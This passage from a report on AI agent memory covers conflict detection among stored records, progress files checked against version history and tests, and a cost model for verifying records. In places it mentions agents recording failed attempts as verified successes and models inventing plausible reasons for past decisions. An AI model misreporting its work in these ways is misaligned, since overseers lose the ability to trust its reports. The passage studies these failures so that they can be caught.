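Shen and colleagues then built software that looks for contradictions among the retrieved records and withholds the older record when two conflict. With the ordinary text, it caught 8 of 18 revoked records and wrongly withheld 22 of 132 current ones. An early version inferred each record's age from its position in the search results. On one system, it kept the revoked policy, withheld the current one and raised the rate of harmful actions from 0 to 100 percent.

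Correcting one record may also leave the records that depend on it uncorrected. Both *PACMI* (2026) and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommend keeping old records as history and reviewing whatever the agent derived from them. *Self-Correcting Long-Horizon Search Agents via Tree-Structured Memory* (2026) describes web search software that repairs the entry where an error began and invalidates everything that followed from it. At the bakery, that rule would correctly remove the promise to start baking on Friday, but it might also remove the record of the butter order, even though that order exists.

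*TRACE* (2026) describes a more selective approach, in which the software first lists every record that the new information might affect, then checks each one against the original observations. For instance, a later conversation about trains wouldn't cancel a travel plan, but a confirmed change of destination could cancel a recommendation for the old destination.

### Progress files, version history and tests

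Developers of coding agents often combine a progress file, in which the agent describes the state of the work in its own words, with version history and automated tests. Version history keeps a dated copy of the code at each saved change, and the tests check whether the code behaves as expected. An agent starting a new session can read the file, look at the latest changes and run the tests before it adds anything. If the file lists login as working but the login test fails, the agent can tell from one test run that the note is wrong or outdated.

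Some of these sources are more independent of the agent than others. The agent usually writes the descriptions attached to its saved changes, so a description such as "login fixed" is another of its own notes. If the agent also wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. The code and the result of running it are better evidence.

Running the same tasks with a progress file alone and with the file, history and tests together would measure the benefit, but none of the compaction and memory experiments described so far made that comparison. The closest evidence comes from Salle and colleagues, who found that scores on long coding tasks hardly fell after many compactions and attribute this to the agent's access to its files.

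An agent that has the tools may also use them badly. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) separates three ways this can happen: the agent may not start a check, the check may give the wrong result, or the agent may find an error and fail to correct it. Project Vend's compulsory price lookups dealt with the first. For recording results, *RSIAgent* (2026) instructs the agent to review its whole memory with the evidence from an outside check still in view, and not to record a failed attempt as a verified success.

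### Which records are worth checking

In another invented example, the bakery's agent has 200 records, of which 5 percent (10) are false. Checking a record costs $2 and always gives the right answer. Forty of the records support actions that the agent can't undo, such as payments, and acting on a false one costs $200. The other 160 support actions that it can undo for $10. Two of the 40 are false, as are 8 of the 160, and the agent acts on each record once.

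| Records checked | Cost of checks | Cost of errors | Total | Total with imperfect checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $480 | $480 | $480 |
| All 200 | $400 | $0 | $400 | $800 |
| The 40 behind irreversible actions | $80 | $80 | $160 | $276 |

With perfect checks, a record is worth checking if

$p \times L > c$

where $p$ is the chance that it is false, $L$ is the cost of acting on it if it is, and $c$ is the cost of the check. Here, a check pays for itself only if an error would cost more than $40. The advantage of selective checking depends on errors having different costs. If every error cost $60, checking all 200 records would be cheapest, at $400, compared with $560 for checking 40 and $600 for checking none.

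The last column uses the error rates from Zhu and colleagues' review of lessons, in which the check catches 88 percent of false records but also rejects 18 percent of true ones. Each true record it rejects costs $10 in delay. Checking everything is now the most expensive choice, because the check rejects about 34 true records.

A real agent wouldn't know these numbers in advance, and it can't pick out the 40 records unless it knows which ones each action depends on. The example also leaves out the copying of errors from one note to another. If the agent is likely to base other notes on a record, an error in it does more harm, and checking it early becomes worthwhile even if the first action is easy to undo.

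### What an agent can't look up

Some records can't be checked against an outside source. Suppose the bakery's owner tells the agent aloud never to buy from a certain mill, and no recording or database entry of the instruction exists. The agent can ask her to confirm it, but if she has forgotten her exact words or changed her mind, her answer will establish what she wants now, not what she said before.

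Intentions are also hard to check against outside evidence. A calendar can show that the owner has booked extra staff for Sundays, but not whether she plans to open every week. Reasons are even harder to check. If a note says the agent chose a dairy for its reliability, delivery records can show whether the dairy is reliable, but not whether that was why the agent chose it. A model asked to reconstruct the reason may produce a plausible one that played no part in the decision.

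Reconciliation also can't restore most of the instructions that compaction drops. Software therefore has to keep the user's exact words, with the date and the speaker, and the agent has to ask again before taking an action it can't undo.
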